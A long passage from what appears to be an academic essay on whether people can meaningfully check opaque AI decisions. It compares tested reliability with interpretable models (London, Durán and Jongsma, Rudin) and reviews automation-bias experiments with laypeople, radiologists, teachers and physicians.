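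If the officers caught most of the wrong refusals without overturning many correct ones, Green's charge of false security would not hold for that bank. Without running the test, the bank would have no grounds for telling the plumber that its officers protect him from the model's mistakes.

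## The case for relying on tested performance or on readable models

A bank that doubts its officers would catch the model's mistakes can try to rely less on their checks. It can test the opaque model until the results justify following it, or it can use a model that people can read. Several philosophers defend relying on testing, mostly with medical examples. The best-known advocate of readable models is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University.

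### Medicine's precedent

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already depends on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients do better justifies these prescriptions. London would treat a model the same way. Its developers should validate it for a specific task and compare it with existing practice in trials on new patients, and hospitals should then use it only for that task.

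London also thinks explanations have a worse record in medicine than people assume. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. He argues that if hospitals choose a less accurate model because its reasoning sounds right, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need.

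Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, turn this comparison into a procedure. They borrow from London and his co-author Jonathan Kimmelman the idea that a drug is not a treatment by itself. Trials produce information about the dose, patients and outcomes for which it works, and the limits beyond which it stops working. Ratti and Zuchowski want a model to come with similar information about the conditions in which its developers built it, its measured performance and its intended use. This information should give people reasons to believe the model works where it was built, and let them judge whether a new setting is similar enough.

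The comparison with medicine doesn't support deferring to a model without looking at the case. A doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug still has to judge whether the patient resembles those it helped. Similarly, the loan officer would have to check that the plumber belongs to the population on which the bank tested its model, and that the record is his. This is much less work than examining every ground for the refusal, and she can do it without knowing how the model weighs its inputs. The bank could automate part of the check by flagging applicants unlike any in the test records.

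### What makes an opaque model reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend *computational reliabilism*. On this theory, people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if they can't follow that process. A reliable process is one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the theory for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, and Durán and Jongsma apply it to medical AI. In their example, hospital staff may trust a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it is reliable, even if nobody can retrace the calculation.

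In the formal version, the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system whose earlier success was luck. This explains why a good record has to reflect something lasting about the system, but it doesn't set a minimum probability that the results are trustworthy. A dosing system that was wrong one time in twenty could meet this condition, though no hospital should accept that error rate.

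Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of reliability:

- *Verification and validation* compare the system's calculations with known solutions and its results with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis* investigates whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations* shows which methods of design and coding have worked before.
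- *Expert knowledge* brings in specialists' judgments of the system.

They would also count some transparency about the model's inner workings as an indicator, though they are inconsistent about whether reliability requires it. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they accept that estimates of a model's uncertainty could be another. They do not rank the indicators, so a bank cannot use the theory to decide whether a model is reliable when it validates well but the bank's experts distrust it.

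On this view, high accuracy alone does not make a model reliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists built in 2016 to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had probably found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán denies that this justifies believing anyone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network's categories had no connection with research on either. An institution could reject such a model without examining its internal workings or reviewing its decisions one by one.

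Durán and Jongsma also argue that a result's reliability is not enough to justify acting on it. They imagine a system that accurately predicts which premature babies are at increased risk of a dangerous infection. For safety's sake, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction cannot settle which to do, so Durán and Jongsma want doctors to stay involved. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues found some of the argument compelling but focused their criticism on this gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma replied that how much weight such systems should have in treatment decisions is indeed still an open question. They added that doctors must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether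 the input data are good.

Under the theory, doctors should not defer blindly to a model, but the duties they keep do not come from its opacity. They would have to weigh the side effects of antibiotics even if the model were perfectly readable. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a system's reliability gives people *defeasible* reasons to use its outputs, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn. The loan officer has such evidence if she learns that the plumber missed his payments while in hospital, but the theory does not require her to look for it in every file.

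### When conditions change, or an average hides a group

Ratti and Zuchowski illustrate changed conditions with a model that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates, and a few years later these symptoms are less common among infected people. Staff can foresee the problem only if they know that the model uses those symptoms, or can connect what it has learned to what they know about the disease. Opacity therefore makes this kind of failure harder to anticipate, however good the original tests were.

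Ratti and Zuchowski answer that developers should record where the training data came from and whom they represent, so that a hospital can check whether its patients and equipment are similar. London also wants regular audits after adoption. These measures would have helped with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Durán thinks it was only locally reliable. It succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. This disagreement was a good reason to test the system again before anyone deferred to it, though it does not prove that the system was wrong.

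Documentation works less well when the change affects everyone at once. If interest rates double, the bank's records may not show whether the model's accuracy depended on low rates. The bank must then decide whether to suspend the model, long before it can test the model on new loans.

A model's average accuracy can also hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose the bank tests its model on 900 employees and 100 self-employed applicants, and the model is wrong about 36 of the employees and 30 of the self-employed. It is right in 93.4 percent of all cases but wrong about 30 percent of self-employed applicants like the plumber. Ratti and Zuchowski cite a real example from 2021, in which models trained on three radiology datasets performed poorly for underserved populations.

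Their remedy is to report results separately for each important group, as guidelines for medical AI already recommend. This misses groups that nobody thought of and works badly for small ones. If the test included only twelve self-employed plumbers, two errors among them could easily be due to chance.

Group results also complicate the advice to follow the person or the model, whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that reliability can be compared at many levels, with different results. The model might predict better than the officer across all applicants, while the officer predicts better for the self-employed. The article concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet settle whom to follow when a doctor and a model disagree. Even if the bank used the narrowest group for which it had enough data, people would still have to choose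 the group.

Sometimes the test data are wrong. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a 2020 study whose model seemed to detect cancer from traces of microbes with 95 to 100 percent accuracy. In 2023 other researchers invalidated the result. Some of the supposedly microbial DNA was probably human, since microbe databases are known to contain mislabelled human sequences. The model also associated cancers with microbes never before reported in human disease, including some from extreme environments, which was another warning sign. Ratti and Zuchowski draw the lesson that researchers should document their data and compare results with what their field already knows. But researchers could spot the strange microbes only because they could see which ones the model used, and this gives some support to the demand for readable models.

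### Rudin's objection to explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than adopt an opaque model and add explanations. An added explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, the institution could discard the original and use the simpler model instead. If the two models agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation misdescribes the other 10 percent, and a person reviewing a decision cannot tell whether it is one of them.

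Even an imitation that always matched the original model's output could misrepresent how the original produced it. Rudin's example is a model that predicts new arrests from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could imitate it fairly well by using race, which the original did not use. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case. Its journalists built a model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too.

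Durán and Jongsma also distrust added explanations, but their reason is that the program producing them may itself be opaque, so its users would need grounds for trusting it too. They conclude that hospitals should look for evidence that the model is reliable, while Rudin concludes that hospitals should replace it.

Neither argument shows that explanations are useless. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this. Even an imperfect explanation, evidently, can catch a gross error.

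### Does readability cost accuracy?

London's argument assumes that hospitals may have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. Rudin says they often don't have to. She finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables with meaningful columns, such as income, debts and missed payments.

Her evidence most relevant to the plumber comes from a 2018 credit-scoring competition. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and one she had helped build won a prize. In an earlier project on electrical failures in New York City, the methods she compared differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Predictions improved more when the team used readable results to find and correct faults in the data.

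Rudin also compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model consisting of three rules. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. This is strong evidence against buying a secret tool, but weaker evidence about complex ones, because Rudin herself says COMPAS would probably be interpretable if the company published it.

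Rudin gives a general reason to expect that accurate readable models exist. When data are limited, many different models often predict almost equally well. She calls this group of models a *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a theory, and the bank would have to try building a simple model to find out whether one predicts well enough on its own data. In the pneumonia project, for example, the neural network clearly beat logistic regression on one of the two datasets.

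### Reading a points score

The program that found the three rules searched for the list that minimised

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A related program, RiskSLIM, chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 and also penalises each extra item. It produced the following score for the risk that a person will be arrested within three years of release from prison:

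| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A longer record of prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has two points and a 73.1 percent risk of arrest. If he were 30, he would have one point and a risk of 50 percent, and at 40 he would have no points and a risk of 26.9 percent. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

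Before anyone is scored, a judge or a defence lawyer can see from this that the score ignores how serious the latest crime was and whether the person has a job or somewhere to live. They can also see that it counts arrests that never led to a conviction, and that it drops abruptly on a person's 25th birthday. Someone might object that arrests under local ordinances reflect how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. If the objection succeeds, removing that item changes the score for everybody. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

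People can also check a readable model's arithmetic and entries, and a prisoner could check his five items himself. Rudin notes that if typists make errors in 1 percent of COMPAS's entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error. With 130 entries and independent errors, the figure would be about 73 percent.

Even this readable score shows only that people over 40 are arrested less often, not why, and London warns that a readable model may lead people to mistake such associations for causes. The score also doesn't settle individual cases, since half of the people with one point will not be arrested. But a person weighing a case can see what the score leaves out and take it into account. Rudin's proposal is therefore compatible with case-by-case checking, although she rejects the idea that institutions should accept an opaque model and rely on checks to make it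 safe.

### Images, text and general-purpose models

The points score is readable because its inputs are already meaningful. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a similar score for seizures in intensive care, built with Massachusetts General Hospital. Neurologists there assess risk partly from patterns in recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and they need extensive training to recognise these patterns. Someone has to identify and name the patterns in the raw signal before a short score can use them.

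A list of pixels and points would mean nothing to a reader, so for photographs Rudin's group built a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. It may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images, and it adds up these similarities to reach its answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on, though harder to train. But they are less readable than the points score, because a user who sees that the network matched two heads still doesn't know how it measured their similarity.

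Free text raises a similar problem. The New York project included written repair tickets, and its best models used meaningful features that the team had built from the data. A bank could likewise reduce the plumber's covering letter to a few items, such as whether he explains a gap in his income. But if it used a language model to extract them, that step would be opaque instead. A general-purpose language model, which can answer almost any request in writing, has no fixed list of inputs or outcomes to which anyone could assign points. Rudin's examples include no readable substitute for such a model, but they do give reason to ask whether a bank needs a language model to predict defaults.

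General-purpose models also pose a problem for those who rely on testing. London wants institutions to validate a system for each specific use, but people can use such a model in ways that nobody listed. A bank that had tested one only on summarising loan files would have no grounds for letting it recommend refusing loans.

Rudin proposes two rules for governments. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were. She admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but thinks a flawed model would be worse. Neither rule settles whether to use a black box that is clearly better. Rudin had not found a high-stakes problem that required one, while London would use it if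 good trials confirmed its advantage. A slightly less accurate interpretable model might still lead to better decisions if the people using it caught more of its errors.

### Four answers for the day of adoption

Suppose a public loan fund is about to adopt the model that refused the plumber. The four positions lead to different recommendations for the fund, though it could combine several of them.

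| Position | What the fund does on the day it adopts the model | What happens to the plumber's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Check every decision | Gives its officers full files, enough time and the power to override | An officer examines the grounds before the letter goes out |
| Approve the model first (Green) | Starts using it only if it has published evidence that the model and any reviewers do their jobs, and won public approval | The fund follows the approved plan, which may or may not include a reviewer |
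| Rely on tested performance (London; Ratti and Zuchowski) | Restricts the model to the uses and applicants covered by its tests, publishes results by group and schedules audits | The refusal normally stands if he falls within the tested limits |
| Use a readable model (Rudin) | Compares the model with the best readable one, and adopts the readable one if it does as well | He and the officer can see which items counted against him and what the score left out |

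## Whether opacity makes people check more

People who cannot see into a model may examine its outputs less closely than people who can. This is at least as plausible as the view that opacity makes them check more. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical practitioners need to understand how a model arrives at its recommendations to engage with them critically. If that is right, opacity would discourage checking.

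Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported the most direct early test in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses before each one, so they could not change the hypotheses to fit the results.

### Pricing apartments with a visible or a hidden model

The participants were laypeople in the United States who did small online tasks for pay. They estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a simple model. One version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. A second version used eight features and gave almost identical prices. For each version, some participants saw the arithmetic and others saw only the resulting price. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment, including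 the number of bedrooms.

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were traps. One had a single bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, although it had sold for about $650,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

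3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model's price is far too high because it does not account for how unusual it is for a one-bedroom apartment to have three bathrooms. People who could see the model's arithmetic gave estimates about $37,000 closer to that wrong price than people who could not, judging by the statistics that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report. The second experiment repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people, and the pattern was the same.

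The table converts their test statistics into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. It shows how much further the people with a hidden model moved from the wrong price of the three-bathroom apartment.

| Experiment | People compared | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices cut to a tenth | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
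| 4: no notice about the odd layout | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: with a notice about the odd layout | 403 | 0.00 |

Even the larger gaps are modest. With a gap of 0.37, a randomly chosen person with the hidden model would make a bigger correction than one with the visible model about 60% of the time. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups in the first two experiments did not differ reliably in how far they moved from the model's price, although people with the visible model made less accurate final estimates.

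In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. The gap disappeared, and people with the visible model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing an apartment unaided had made people notice its layout. But this is a comparison between experiments, and the third differed in other ways, such as having a shorter practice round and not asking people to guess the model's price.

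The fourth experiment tested the idea about noticing. Half the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which asked them to take this into account. The warning improved correction by about a third of a standard deviation overall, and on the three-bathroom apartment it removed the gap between the visible and hidden models. On an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap fell from 0.35 to 0.17, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

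### Overload or suspicion

The first two experiments seem to support the prediction, since people corrected a serious error more when they could not see the model. But the prediction also implies that people examine an output because they are unwilling to trust a model they can't follow, and the experiments give little sign of this.

People who could not see how a model worked were no more sceptical of its predictions for ordinary apartments. They followed a hidden eight-feature model about as closely as others followed a shorter model whose workings were visible. People who could see all eight features at work departed most from the predictions. In the first experiment, people reported slightly less confidence in the hidden eight-feature model than in the shorter visible one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not change how closely they followed it. The second experiment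 found no reliable difference in confidence.

People who couldn't see how the model worked guessed too low when asked to predict the model's price for the odd apartments, apparently because they wrongly assumed it would allow for the strange layout. They may then have kept their own estimates closer to that lower guess. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step.

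Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think information overload is a more likely explanation than suspicion. In their account, people who were reading the model's weights had less attention left for the apartment, and the notice brought them back to it. The notice contained no information about the model's reliability, so it is hard to see why it would have closed a gap caused by suspicion. Still, nobody recorded what participants looked at, and the researchers say only that overload "seemingly" caused the effect.

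On the two-bathroom apartment, participants who had no model made better estimates than those who had one, so hiding the model's workings did not make people careful in absolute terms either.

The visible model did help the researchers, who designed the trap apartments by reading the $350,000 weight on bathrooms and working out where it would make the prediction wrong. The asthma rule in Pittsburgh likewise helped people who were examining the model rather than a patient. A bank could therefore have analysts read a model's weights but keep them off the loan officer's screen unless she asks for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it.

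The experiments also don't directly test Ribeiro's remark about complex models, because the hidden model was simple arithmetic that participants weren't shown. Participants earned a flat $1 to $2.50 whether or not they were right, and could not investigate anything beyond the eight facts on the screen. A professional responsible for a patient might behave differently.

### Three hospital departments

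For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019, observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Three departments used neural networks to help find lung cancer, find breast cancer and estimate the bone age of children with delayed growth. All three tools had done well in published tests, but they provided no reasons for their results.

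The radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the tool's result, and the two differed in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. This made radiologists in every department less certain, because they could not find out what the tool's result was based on. Their response varied by department.

| Department | Workload | Material for checking a result | Usual response |
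|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | High, with strong pressure to work quickly | Detailed CT scans that they could view in slices and at different contrasts, plus earlier scans | Examined the marked area again, then accepted or overruled the result |
| Breast cancer | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Mammograms, earlier images and medical records | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed the result |
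| Bone age | Seven or eight cases a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked at the same images again and kept their own answer |

The tool marked three areas that one lung radiologist had not. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. His colleagues valued the tool because it sometimes found things they had missed. When it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged the technician, then telephoned, and put the case aside while she waited.

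The breast radiologists had also used their tool for years but had concluded that it marked too much harmless tissue to be worth their time. In the bone-age department, the tool gave results such as 11 years and 8 months, while the radiologists worked in whole years and had no way to find out where the extra months came from. A map showing which parts of the X-ray most influenced the result was technically possible, but the hospital had not installed it.

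Questioning a result took time. Lebovitz and colleagues give no figure, but they report that radiologists in all three departments spent longer even on simple cases. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when in doubt, but the tools provided one for every patient. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy such tools to save time may press staff to work faster, which would discourage them from questioning results.

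The researchers could not establish whether the questioning led to better diagnoses, because they had no long-term results for the patients. Ignoring a tool can also have drawbacks. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague who studied the new images judged it harmless. The tool may have been right, and considering the absence of a mark might have spared the patient another visit.

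These observations count against the idea that opacity is enough to make people check. The three tools were about equally opaque, yet only one department regularly questioned the results. Regulatory guidelines for the lung and breast tools already required radiologists to reach an independent judgment first, so opacity was not what made them study the images.

### When people check a language model's answers

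These tools predate the wide use of general-purpose language models. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded how people check such a model's answers. They gave eight hard medical questions to 192 American residents who had university degrees and no medical job. Each question came with an answer that a language model had written in advance, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web in the same window before deciding whether to accept it.

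One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw an estimate of the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its argument, or shading on individual words. According to the logs, people who saw no estimate opened links for about 56 percent of questions and searched the web for 34 percent. Those who saw a score for each step opened links for 32 percent and searched for 25 percent. The other two displays made no significant difference. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower click rates than these for the step-by-step group, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

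This is probably the best recent support for the prediction, because people who knew less about an answer's weak points did more outside checking. But the scores described only one answer and did not reveal how the model worked. The extra checking also did not lead to noticeably better decisions. People with no estimate were right 65.7 percent of the time, and people with step-by-step scores were right 64.6 percent of the time. Without any estimate, people still accepted about half of the wrong answers, even though they had a search box.

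Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent but did not significantly change how often people checked. Information about uncertainty can therefore reduce checking or increase agreement without making people more accurate.

People's reports of their own checking are weaker evidence, but they include reasons. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans, conducted in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13 percent said they always did.

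Other surveys are less reassuring. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite one in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66 percent of employees relied on it without checking its accuracy. These figures are compatible with those of Kelley and colleagues, since someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully report checking sometimes.

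The people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they checked because they had seen the system make mistakes, because the result was for work, or because an answer looked wrong. Those who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the system, or checking would waste the time the system had saved them. The reported reasons do not include being unable to see how the system works. Some people trusted it because they misunderstood how it works, thinking, for instance, that its access to the whole internet meant it must be right.

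Knowing about errors does not always reduce trust. Ryser and colleagues questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About half of the users among them said false answers had not changed how much they trusted these systems. Others said they trusted the answers less when more was at stake.

### Checking, ignoring and deferring

People can respond to an opaque output in at least three ways. They can check it, as the lung radiologists did. They can ignore it and rely on their own judgment, as the breast radiologists usually did. Or they can defer to it, as teachers in one study did when they let an AI grader's harsh marks stand despite rating the grader poorly.

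People who ignore a model do not examine its output, though they can appear healthily sceptical. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) report an experiment in which 372 Danish primary care physicians read descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The physicians gave a diagnosis and a treatment, received a further piece of evidence, and then answered again. Some were told that the evidence was an AI prediction, and others that it was the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The evidence was equally accurate under both labels.

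The physicians changed their beliefs 41 percent less when the evidence carried the AI label, and about a third of them largely ignored it. The experiment measured how much weight they gave the prediction, not whether they investigated it. Those who did use the prediction treated positive and negative results as equally informative, which they were not, and when they also saw a second signal that added nothing new, they counted it as independent evidence. Overall, the AI signal led to more antibiotic prescriptions. Scepticism about AI therefore did not make the physicians more careful with the evidence.

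It is also unclear whether the physicians were reacting to opacity, since dipsticks are more familiar to them than AI predictions. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told laypeople that the same predictions, whose basis was hidden, came from either a model or a human expert. The stated source made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the predictions.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things may determine whether professionals question a tool: whether they expect it to reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other material they can examine. The lung radiologists expected to learn something and had detailed scans to search. The breast radiologists had very little time and expected little from the tool, while the bone-age radiologists had almost nothing new to look at. With only three departments, nobody can tell which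 mattered most.

High stakes are evidently not enough to make people check. People in the surveys say they check more when a result is important, but the breast radiologists were making life-or-death judgments and still dismissed most of what their tool marked.

Ignoring a model is easiest for someone who has already reached a judgment, as all these radiologists and physicians had. A loan officer who sees the model's refusal as soon as she opens the plumber's application hasn't formed a judgment yet, so to ignore the model she would have to assess him from the beginning. If she has two minutes and no reason to expect a mistake, deferring takes the least work.

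She may still check a refusal that looks strange. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11 percent of those who answered said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when an error is hard to spot. If the model refused the plumber because of another man's default, the refusal would look ordinary until someone opened the file.

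## Whether reviewers find the errors, and what helps them

A loan officer who opens the plumber's file may still overlook the other man's default, or see it and trust the model anyway. Psychologists began to measure such failures in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying aircraft.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, gives detailed figures for a similar experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In that experiment, eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target in position while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or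 their aircraft passed a marked point.

For half of the students, a computer was meant to announce these events and give the right response. It failed on 12 of the 100 events. It did not announce six of them, and for the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told the students that the computer could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The table shows the average number of events the students handled correctly, calculated from Skitka's figures.

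| Events | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the computer was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that it did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 at which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On average, students with the computer missed 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the computer outperformed those with it. In Skitka's report, that is true only of the events on which the computer failed. The computer helped so much with the other 88 events that the students who had it did better overall.

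On average, the students thought the computer announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so excessive faith in it does not explain these errors very well. But students who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on *complacency*, which means poor monitoring of a system that usually works. They explained both partly in terms of attention. Complacency appears when a person has several things to do at once and her manual tasks compete with the automated one for her attention. She has little reason to watch a reliable system, so she attends to something else, which causes no problem until the system fails. On this account, a reviewer can miss an error without having decided to trust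 the system.

Skitka's students fit the account only in part. Steering with the joystick required constant attention, the condition under which complacency should appear. But students with the computer steered no better than the others, so any attention they withdrew from the gauges did not improve their steering.

### Teachers, physicians and radiologists

Errors should be easiest to correct when the evidence is on the screen and needs no interpretation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's answers to a five-part exercise. A list showed which answers were right, so teachers could find the fair mark by counting. Each teacher also saw a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an automated grader.

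For about half of the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark of 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away from the fair mark in either case.

| Suggested mark | Supposed source | Average distance from the fair mark | As a share of the three-point error |
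|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
| Too harsh | Automated grader | 1.58 | 53% |
| Too lenient | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |
| Too lenient | Automated grader | 1.81 | 60% |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22 percent larger under the AI label. This figure adjusts for differences between the teachers; the unadjusted averages differ by only about 14 percent. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. A wrong refusal resembles a harsh mark, so the plumber's case is closer to the one where the AI label left a larger error.

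The label matters less here than how much error remained under either one. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the suggested mark, their own marks were on average at least about half as far from the fair mark as the suggestion was. Some of this gap may reflect disagreement about marking. Several teachers told the researchers that they allow for illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's family circumstances, and a kind teacher might give more than 2 out of 10 for one right answer without seeing a suggested mark. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggested mark from the teachers' own habits.

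Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the grader as competent and accountable. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers answered questions about the grader only after marking the exercise, and in both situations they rated the automated grader as less able than a human colleague. The AI label made a clear difference among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among older, less qualified or less confident teachers. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the hope that people comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

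Training in how AI systems fail doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial run in the summer of 2025 by a group led by Ihsan Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences. The group recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

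Three physicians who did not know which group was which scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with sound advice and 73.3 percent with partly flawed advice, and the difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participating physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with partly flawed advice.

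These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, the preferred diagnosis was right in about 62 percent of those. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

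Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed recommendations made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

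Experience seems to give some protection. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports the share they rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
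| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |
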